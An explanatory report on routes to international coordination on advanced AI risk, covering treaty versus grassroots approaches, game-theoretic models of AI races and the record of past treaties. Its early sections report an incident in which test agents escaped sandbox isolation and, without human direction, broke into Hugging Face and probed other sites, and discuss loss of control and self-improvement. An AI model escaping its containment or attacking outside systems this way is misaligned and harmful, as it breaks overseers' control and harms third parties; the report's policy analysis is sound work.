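# Top-down and bottom-up routes to international coordination on advanced AI risk

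## Why governments might need to coordinate, and two ways to get there

International coordination on advanced AI risk means governments acting together to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. "Advanced AI" covers today's most capable general-purpose systems and the successors that developers expect to build, up to systems that surpass humans in most fields. Several heads of government, the chief executives of some leading AI companies and many researchers now call for international action, but they disagree on how to bring it about. Some want governments to negotiate a treaty or set up an international body. Others work lower down, by briefing officials, taking jobs in ministries, protesting outside company offices, or pushing for a law in one place in the hope that other places copy it.

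### Why the risks cross borders

Official warnings focus mainly on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 explainer from the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, describes one way this could happen. AI companies already use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. If people are no longer involved at all, the result is recursive self-improvement. The institute worries mainly that development could outpace efforts to measure what systems can do and test their safeguards. It adds that people still set the research priorities, and that progress could slow as well as speed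 up.

The institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, told Parliament that the institute thinks AI could, on its current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but is not certain of this, as Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A system that escaped its operators' control could reach machines in any country through the internet, whatever the law in its developer's home country.

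Misuse of AI in one country can harm others just as easily. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that people could use AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). An epidemic that begins in one country rarely stays there. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download and run them, so one company's decision makes the model available to users in every other country, including those who would misuse it.

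Accidents under competitive pressure are a more ordinary worry. A company that fears a rival's next release might test its own system for two weeks instead of two months and miss a flaw.

An incident in July 2026 made the discussion much less hypothetical, and much of the politics since then refers to it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability, with the usual safeguards reduced. Agents that were meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another got past both barriers and, without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a separate company whose platform hosts AI models for others to use. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. In August it published a fuller account, on the same day as an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. The reviewers estimated that about 1,200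 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The logs were incomplete, and the reviewers used other AI agents to help read them, as Exame noted in *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). OpenAI conceded that signs from as early as May could have prompted it to act sooner, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

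Hugging Face, like OpenAI, is an American company, so the July attack did not cross a national border. But *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports that outside researchers alleged agents linked to OpenAI had also touched other sites, including a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after third parties had made them public. A German official would have depended on volunteers to find out what an American company's test had done on German servers. Unsurprisingly, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who disagree about much else, all asked at the Security Council meeting for some shared system of reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua.

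### Why one country's caution may not be enough

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also told the meeting that individual countries cannot contain these risks. This claim needs explaining, because a cautious government could forbid dangerous work on its own soil.

Governments might need to coordinate partly because when one of them slows AI development alone, the others carry on. In July, Axios described the same problem among American labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The labs' leaders were coming round to the idea of a slowdown, but no lab could risk slowing down alone. A lab that does so hands its lead to its rivals, which probably build the same systems soon after. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back. A national law can solve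 this among the companies of one country by slowing them all at once, but the same problem then arises between countries. The Associated Press reported that US President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, and a government that thinks in those terms has the same reason as a lab not to slow down alone.

Restraint also matters more from some governments than from others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If he is right, restraint by most governments would change little, because they lack that capacity anyway. Restraint by either of the two countries would matter a great deal, but each can cite the other as a reason not to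 hold back.

Countries also differ in their AI laws and in how much they spend on oversight. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, argued that the legal differences produce uneven levels of safety and oversight in a market where AI services cross borders freely. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press, although more of the leading developers are American than British.

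One country's caution can still help. A careful state can develop tests that others adopt, or show that safety rules do not wreck an industry. If a country well ahead of the rest slowed down, the frontier would also advance more slowly until others caught up. The argument for coordination requires only that caution at home does little to reduce a danger that begins abroad.

### Two routes

*Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* is a useful place to start because it divides the problem plainly. It is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people argued about AI risk long before most governments did. The writer admits to knowing "basically nothing about any of this" and to spending about three hours on the work. The post is also old. In the comments, the writer mentions that Andrew Yang had just left the race for the Democratic presidential nomination, which dates that exchange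 to early 2020. The division of the problem has held up better than the observation that neither American party talks about AI risk, which is now outdated.

Half of the problem, on this account, is "where to go". Imagine that the world had managed to coordinate on stopping AI risk, and ask what arrangement it would have used. The writer calls this the top-down way of looking at the matter, and lists four answers in rough order of ease:

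1. an international treaty;
2. a weak supranational organisation, such as the UN;
3. a strong supranational organisation, which the writer pictures as the European Union on a world scale;
4. a single world state.

The writer gives no argument for this order, though it matches how much authority states would have to give up under each arrangement. The first two places look doubtful. The UN already exists and already has a scientific panel on AI, while the "Manchester compact" that Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign in November 2027 was still only a British proposal in December 2026, as Al Bayan pointed out. Governments agree more readily to a panel that advises them than to a treaty that forbids them something. How much an arrangement demands of governments probably predicts its difficulty better than whether it is a treaty or an organisation.

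The writer thinks a harder option, such as a strong world body, could also address other threats to humanity's survival, like engineered pandemics or nuclear war, whereas a treaty on AI would do little about them. But more global coordination also carries some risk of ending in a global tyranny. The writer credits this worry to one of two economists, Bryan Caplan or Robin Hanson, but isn't sure which.

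The other half of the problem is "how to get there from here". The bottom-up view starts with what people who already worry about AI risk could do, and the writer sees three options. They can work on their own, outside states. They can persuade those who already hold power in states to care enough to carry out their share of a solution, rather than just agree that the subject is important. Or they can get people who already care into positions of power.

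Each approach has a weakness. Work outside states will fall short if the problem turns out to require state action. Both political approaches run into the institutional failures that Eliezer Yudkowsky catalogued in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, and persuasion also faces what the post calls the "lemons problem". In economics, this problem arises when buyers cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, so they distrust them all and honest sellers suffer. The post does not spell out how this applies to persuasion, but a clear parallel is a minister who hears urgent warnings from many people on many subjects and lacks the knowledge to pick out the sound ones.

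The top-down route means seeking coordination on advanced AI risk through agreements between governments and through international bodies that bind or guide everyone below them. The bottom-up route means seeking it through people, organisations, companies and single jurisdictions whose separate actions add up or spread.

In the post, top-down thinking describes the goal and bottom-up thinking describes how to reach it, whereas the definitions above treat both as ways to reach coordination. A diplomat who drafts a treaty clause is already taking the top-down route. A rule that begins in one jurisdiction and that companies then follow everywhere could produce some coordination without a treaty, a possibility that does not obviously fit any of the post's three classes. The routes can also combine, since campaigners may win over a minister who then negotiates the treaty.

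### Level and position

People who try to influence AI policy differ in the level of decision they want to shape and in whether they work as insiders or outsiders. The decision may be international, national, local or internal to a company. Insiders work within government or its trusted circle, while outsiders apply pressure or offer advice from beyond it. Equating "top-down" with officials and "bottom-up" with activists confuses these two distinctions.

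| Actor | Level of the decision | Position | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty negotiator | International | Insider | Top-down |
| Legislator's aide | National or local | Insider | Bottom-up |
| Think-tank adviser | Mostly national | Outsider, unless officials bring the adviser into their circle | Bottom-up |
| Protester | Any, often national or company | Outsider | Bottom-up |
| Company safety lead | Company | Outsider to government | Bottom-up |

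People most often misclassify the legislator's aide. The aide has a government pass and may draft actual law, but works on one country's rules, which contribute to international coordination only if other countries match them or a treaty includes them. The company safety lead is hard to classify for a different reason. This person is an insider within the firm, and some campaigners use "insider" for anybody who works within a powerful institution, including a large AI company. In relation to government, the safety lead is an outsider, although officials tend to return their calls.

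People outside government can also use a bottom-up method, such as a petition, to ask for top-down coordination. Axios reported that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development.

### The case against global coordination

Some people reject global coordination on AI as undesirable or impossible. R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* makes both arguments. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that trying to control AI through a worldwide regulator would be unwise and would probably fail. It considers calls for bans or pauses futile because no major power will give up a capability while its adversaries pursue it, openly or in secret. It also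 warns that efforts to remove one existential risk can create another, such as war. It wants the United States to keep pace with its adversaries while countries, developers and professional bodies stay in continuous contact and develop "soft law", meaning informal norms and agreements.

A commenter under *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* gave more practical reasons for thinking a ban impossible. Experts disagree about which programs are dangerous, so nobody can write down what to ban. Enriched uranium is rare and easy to track, whereas code can spread across the world in moments. A prison sentence will not deter someone who believes that success is close and will make the law irrelevant. Enforcement also has to succeed every time. The same commenter granted that limiting access might be somewhat feasible if dangerous AI required a large bank of specialised chips, and another replied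 that a treaty need only restrain the largest projects. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on compute, the computing power needed to train or run a system. Today's most capable systems need a great deal of it, so the objection applies less to a giant developer than to a lone programmer, at least until methods that need less compute catch up.

Others doubt the danger itself. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", Exame reported. The magazine noted that this is his personal judgement, and the July incident provides no measured rate to compare it with. At the Security Council, Delangue still asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and he described the greatest risk as an asymmetry of power between a few companies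 or countries and everyone else. Someone who shares that fear could reasonably distrust a strong world regulator as much as an unregulated industry. Trump objects more bluntly, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) takes a position between the believers and the sceptics. It suggests to supporters of global governance that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing are too large to ignore. Events since July fit this view only loosely. The Hugging Face breach brought new calls for curbs and at least one proposed compact, but nothing yet that binds the two countries Guterres had in mind, perhaps because the crisis was too small.

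Although sceptical of international coordination, R Street Institute accepts that treaties and other multilateral agreements can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. One of Amodei's proposals to the Security Council, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, would seem to fall within what the institute allows. The institute's examples are also in tension with its premise, because great powers badly wanted nuclear and chemical weapons, yet rivals signed agreements to limit them. The institute could fairly reply that those agreements covered particular weapons, and that it is much harder for a state to hold back a general-purpose technology, with the wealth and military strength it may bring.

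## When rivals keep an agreement: the theory and the record of treaties

Rivals find it harder to keep an agreement than to sign one. A government that promises to hold back on advanced AI must repeatedly decide whether to keep that promise. Its rival faces the same decision, and neither can see what the other decides. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes fairly precisely when both will keep their word. Past treaties support parts of that account, but there are too few good cases to test all of it.

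### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states can each either hold back or race. A state gets T (the temptation) if it races while the other holds back, R (the reward) if both hold back, P (the penalty) if both race, and S if it holds back alone. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S, such as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, produce a prisoner's dilemma. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

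| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back.

Between two companies, a court could solve this problem with a fine of 3 for breaking the agreement, which would make holding back the better choice in every case. But no court can enforce such a fine against a state. In a study of environmental treaties published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the economist Scott Barrett points out that the International Court of Justice can't force a country to defend itself in court or accept a punishment. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing,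 meaning that each party keeps it because doing so is in its own interest.

It can pay if the game repeats. Suppose each state holds back as long as the other does, and races for ever once it detects a breach. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats, and whose rival needs k rounds to notice, gets T for k rounds and P from then on. That is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

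R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival notices after one round, restraint lasts as long as δ is at least 0.5. If it takes three rounds, δ has to be at least the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79. At ten rounds, δ has to be at least 0.93, so governments must be very patient for restraint to last when detection is slow.

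Patience, the weight a government puts on the next round, depends on the chance that there will be a next round as well as on temperament. If a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody finishes the race, its δ for yearly rounds cannot exceed 0.7. It would keep an agreement if breaches were detected within a year, but break it if detection took three years. Other things equal, leaders who expect very powerful AI soon are therefore harder to hold to an agreement, although they may also be the ones who fear the technology most.

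Racing forever to punish a breach hurts the punisher too. Both sides would do better to forgive and return to 3 each, and a state that foresees this has less reason to comply. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore requires that the injured parties want to carry out the punishment. The cheat must cooperate for a while as the others defect. With the payoffs above, the injured state collects 5 during this penance, so it has no reason to end it early. If cheating is detected after one round, one round of penance deters it when δ is at least two-thirds. In an AI race, penance would mean pausing development while the rival catches up or pulls ahead. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that after being caught.

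### When a single breach decides the matter

All of this depends on the injured state still being able to punish. If a state breaches a fishing treaty, the other parties lose some fish and can retaliate the next year. If one undetected breach gives a state a decisive lead in AI, the others may never be able to retaliate, in which case the cheat keeps T for good and never receives P.

A small change to the formula shows how quickly restraint then becomes impossible. Let q be the chance that the cheat gains a permanent lead before its rival notices. The condition becomes δ^k(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. With detection after three rounds and q at 20 per cent, the necessary δ rises from 0.79 to about 0.85. Once q passes 50 per cent, no amount of patience is enough, because the left-hand side stays below 0.5 even when δ equals 1. Detection would then have to come before the breach pays off, however severe the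 punishment that follows it. (How anyone might check an AI agreement that fast is a problem for its verification rules.)

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, would have to meet to give a state a "decisive military advantage". First, it would have to bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If capability improved gradually, other states could keep rough parity through their own projects or interfere with the leader's. Second, it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Plenty of very capable AI systems would meet neither condition. If states expect only a small lead that rivals could close, the repeated game remains more or less intact.

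### When winning the race is dangerous

Now suppose that the winner loses control of its system with probability x and then gets nothing. The temptation, which is the expected payoff from racing against a restrained rival, falls from 5 to T = 5(1 − x). Once x exceeds 40 per cent, this is less than the 3 that joint restraint brings. Each side then does better to show restraint if its rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

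Katzke and Futerman reach this result by accepting the assumptions behind the case for racing. Some American commentators want a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its own makers if it escaped control, and in theory that risk is highest in the kind of rapid leap that the case for racing depends on. Even a controlled system would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, probably more than a liberal democracy could survive.

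They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their term for an assurance game. A more recent paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), also argues that self-interest, rather than altruism, could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Take R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Each state now likes joint restraint best, but still does worst by holding back alone. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p is at least two-thirds.

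A government that puts the probability of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent will therefore race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. If both governments think this way, both race, and each takes the other's conduct as proof that it was right. Inspections raise p in an assurance game, and an honest rival welcomes them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they shorten k so that punishment comes soon enough to deter. The threshold falls as a shared race becomes more dangerous. If P drops from 2 to 1, a probability of one-half is enough for restraint.

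The argument's weak point is that these payoffs depend on beliefs that governments may not share. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent has a T of 4.75 in the example above and is still in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side fears winning, it should expect the other to race, and may then race itself. Katzke and Futerman also assume, without argument, that states put security ahead of dominance. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, which suits an argument aimed at people who believe in the race but leaves open what a doubter should conclude. Their optimism about inspection also depends on their expectation that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which seems doubtful when private companies are building the most advanced systems and selling access to them.

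### How much safety a race uses up

Competitors can race to different degrees, and they can go faster by cutting precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

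A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that event the cut adds a risk of ε. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. At that level no team gains by changing its own safety, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

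Armstrong and colleagues worked out similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At μ = 1, where dropping every precaution makes up for the widest possible gap in capability, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
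| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These results are useful for the direction of each effect, not as forecasts. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and it is the factor that governments can most plausibly change, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. A large μ helps in every case, because teams then gain little by skimping on safety.

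In the model, ignorance about capabilities is safest, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This seems to count against a treaty with inspectors, who might well reveal capabilities, say by counting chips. But inspectors could also confirm that both sides kept their precautions. The model leaves out this possibility, because its teams cannot see or promise anything about s, the safety level, which is what an agreement would govern. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs, and they suggest that friendlier teams could agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

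### Why large treaties tend to be weak

Two states can watch each other, but when 190 are involved, each is tempted to let the others do the work. Barrett's study for FAO includes an example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country earns a net benefit of 3,800 without a treaty and would earn 20,000 if all ten cooperated fully, which would raise the total from 38,000 to 200,000.

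The ten countries cannot reach that outcome voluntarily. When three sign, each signatory earns 4,600 and each outsider earns 6,200, because outsiders enjoy the cleaner air without paying for it. A fourth signatory would earn 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out. So the treaty stops at three members and the total reaches 57,200, only about 12 per cent of the possible gain. The three stay in only because the other two would cut back their efforts if one left. In a larger treaty, one departure hurts the remaining members so little that they cannot credibly threaten to cut back much in response.

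Repeated play allows harsher punishments and larger cooperating groups. With one set of numbers in FAO, at most 67 countries could sustain full cooperation. Barrett's 1998 paper shows more generally that the limit depends on the problem, and can be lower than three countries or as high as 200 or more. But the larger the total gain from cooperating, the fewer countries can sustain it. All the world's countries can cooperate fully only when the gains are small, and a global agreement is then hardly necessary. *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, an article on the economics site VoxEU, summarises the prediction in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) as treaties that are either broad but shallow or deep but narrow.

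If Guterres is right about how few countries matter for advanced AI, the group that needs to cooperate is small, and Barrett expects cooperation to achieve most in small groups. His evidence includes the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had four members and succeeded, according to FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*. However, a country that broke an AI agreement might gain the power to dominate the others, which a country could not do by taking too many seals. The group would also grow if cheaper methods let more countries build dangerous systems.

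Barrett also distinguishes countries that sign a treaty and then cheat from countries that decline to sign, though people tend to call both defection. International law has a strong norm against cheating but none against staying out. In his model, a threat large enough to stop members from leaving is also large enough to stop them from cheating, so deterring free riders is the harder problem. This probably applies only partly to AI, because his model leaves out secret cheating, which is the main worry in an arms race.

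### What treaties achieve on average

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, made the broadest attempt so far to measure what treaties do, using the methods medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to pool, and those covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*.

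The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to torture, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which expresses an effect relative to its statistical uncertainty. This allows comparison, but a high Z-statistic can come from either a large effect or a modest one in a very large data set.

Only trade and finance treaties reliably achieved what their drafters intended. The pooled results showed no measurable benefit for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour, whereas the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which does not concern children, was associated with less child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing for policymakers, Poirier and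 Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

The researchers then examined four features of treaties outside trade and finance: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures, and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

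That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported that enforcement mechanisms appeared in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The finding about enforcement outside trade therefore seems to rest on two environmental treaties. Because none of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, the study cannot show what enforcement does in the field closest to AI. Its finding that oversight and transparency made no difference deserves similar care, because they ought to matter a lot in an assurance game and few of the treaties in the sample dealt with anything resembling one.

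Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, which fits Barrett's argument. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiators weaken the text so that every government will join. Effects were also largest around signing. Studies that looked at ratification found much smaller effects, and studies that looked at entry into force found none, according to Democracy Without Borders. Hoffman attributes this to negotiation changing what governments regard as normal behaviour. The same pattern would appear if governments had already decided to change course and signed to mark the decision.

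Trade agreements succeed partly because their penalties are credible. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against it. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the rules allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs, and that it chose politically painful targets such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the presidential election a year away. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was credible because retaliating suited the EU. Nobody has yet devised a penalty for training a forbidden AI model that would suit the states imposing it equally well.

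### Five agreements

Averages don't show individual cases, so the table lists the five that people usually cite. Two concern weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The other three concern the atmosphere. The starting date is the first formal call by governments for the agreement, except for the BWC, where it is the British proposal that began the talks. Other starting points are defensible. For instance, Ireland had raised the idea behind the NPT at the UN by 1958, and counting from then would add three years.

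| Agreement | From call to entry into force | Who stayed out or left | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1985 to 1989, about 4 years | Almost nobody | Countries phased out the most harmful ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1995 to 2005, about 10 years | The United States never ratified; Canada left in 2012 | Little that anyone can detect in the climate |
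| Paris Agreement (climate) | 2011 to 2016, about 5 years | The United States, which has left twice; a few others never ratified | Nearly every state files a climate pledge; global emissions went on rising |
| NPT | 1961 to 1970, about 8 years | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Nine states now have nuclear weapons, against five that had openly tested them by 1968 |
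| BWC | 1968 to 1975, about 7 years | Israel, among a few others | Open weapons programmes ended; the Soviet Union ran a secret one |

A treaty proposed in late 2026 would take effect around the end of 2030 if it moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol, or in late 2036 if it moved at the pace of the Kyoto Protocol.

The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols look similar, and some delegates to the Montreal talks wanted their protocol to serve as the model for Kyoto. The crucial difference, according to Barrett, is that Montreal restricts trade between parties and non-parties, while Kyoto has nothing comparable to deter free riders. A country outside Montreal lost access to suppliers and customers inside it, and the loss grew with every new member. Once enough countries had joined, joining became the safer choice even for a government that cared little about ozone. The protocol thus turned something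 like a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game.

The underlying payoffs differed too. Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously and Ronald Reagan was pleased to ratify it. By contrast, opponents of Kyoto cited a 95 to 0 Senate vote as proof of a consensus against it, along with the harm they expected to the American economy. It is not clear that any trade clause would have brought the United States into Kyoto against that opposition. The agreements a government can get accepted at home, its win-set, limit what treaty drafters can achieve abroad.

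By Barrett's account, a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require deep cuts, all at once, and Kyoto did none of the three. Its targets for industrialised countries averaged cuts of about 5 per cent. China and India joined because it required no cuts from them. Russia received a surplus of emission entitlements that it could sell. Canada, which had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, was about 25 per cent above that level in 2005. Barrett was writing when the period for counting emissions had only just begun, so these were signs of trouble rather than final results. In 2008 the treaty's compliance system briefly suspended Greece from UN carbon trading for failing to set up a proper system to track its emissions, but the agreement could not force countries to make the cuts they had promised, as Insurance Journal's *Laws May Enforce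 Some Environment Treaties, but Not for Climate Change* (2015) noted.

Climate policy specialists call the Kyoto Protocol top-down and the Paris Agreement bottom-up because of who sets the targets. Governments negotiated Kyoto's legally binding national caps together, whereas under Paris each government chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Both are agreements between governments, so both belong to the top-down route in this report, and Paris doesn't show that coordination can work without such an agreement.

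The pair does illustrate Barrett's trade-off. Paris gained almost universal membership by letting each country decide how deep its own commitment would be. The United States left anyway, and its latest withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, an article on the ozone agreement. It is unclear whether emissions would have grown faster without Paris, because cheaper solar panels and batteries arrived in the same years. An AI agreement on the Paris model, with each government announcing its own safety measures, would probably be the easiest kind to sign, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would not change T, the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates.

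**The NPT.** In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT deserves some of the credit, though American and Soviet security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one. The treaty offers members help with peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for giving up the bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections.

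An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, first exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts. The IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still verifying Iran's compliance, and Iran complied less and less as American sanctions tightened. In the model's terms, k was several years. Detection still came in time to matter, because enriching uranium takes long enough that Iran had not yet gained anything by cheating.

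The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors and relies on members' word and voluntary exchange of information. The Soviet Union was a party but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The first senior scientist to reveal its extent defected in 1989, some 14 years after the convention took effect. With yearly rounds and the payoffs used earlier, both sides would need a δ of at least 0.95 to sustain cooperation when detection is that slow. Governments later discussed adding verification, but the United States rejected a proposed method out of concern for proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI companies would immediately raise the same objection to verification of their own work.

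However, the Soviet breach did not decide the Cold War. Other countries kept their nuclear deterrents, and the convention survived. A treaty on advanced AI could fail in the same way, and recovery would be much harder if a secret programme produced the kind of lead that Katzke and Futerman describe.

The American–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons are the closest to a two-player game. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side inspected the other's forces and exchanged data on them. The United States did not formally accuse Russia of non-compliance until January 2023. By then Russia had stopped inspections, and it soon suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments still said they would stay within the limits on warheads. Rivals can evidently keep a verified agreement for a decade and then lose the verification over a dispute about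 something else. The repeated game does not account for this because it treats each issue separately.

### Why the comparisons mislead

Governments choose which treaties to sign, and that choice distorts nearly every comparison above. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their agreements and that sanctions are rarely available and rarely used. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whom Barrett quotes, replied that states comply so well because they avoid promising anything difficult. On that view, perfect compliance is a warning that a treaty may require little. The 1992 climate convention, for example, had nearly every country as a member and no violations, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

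The weapons treaties have a related problem, which is that states can decide about the weapons before they decide about the treaty. South Africa built several nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and only then joined the NPT in 1991. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the BWC existed. Neither case should be counted as a success of the treaty, because the restraint came first. Similarly, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the NPT because they wanted to keep the option of going nuclear, so being outside it was not what caused them to do so.

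Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are. If repressive governments sign human rights conventions for show, signatories as a group will have poor records whatever the convention's effect. Negotiators also tend to put the most effort into the hardest problems. And the 53 treaties that Hoffman and colleagues covered, out of more than 250,000, are those that someone had already studied with usable numbers. Trade is unusually easy to study this way because customs offices record the goods that cross borders.

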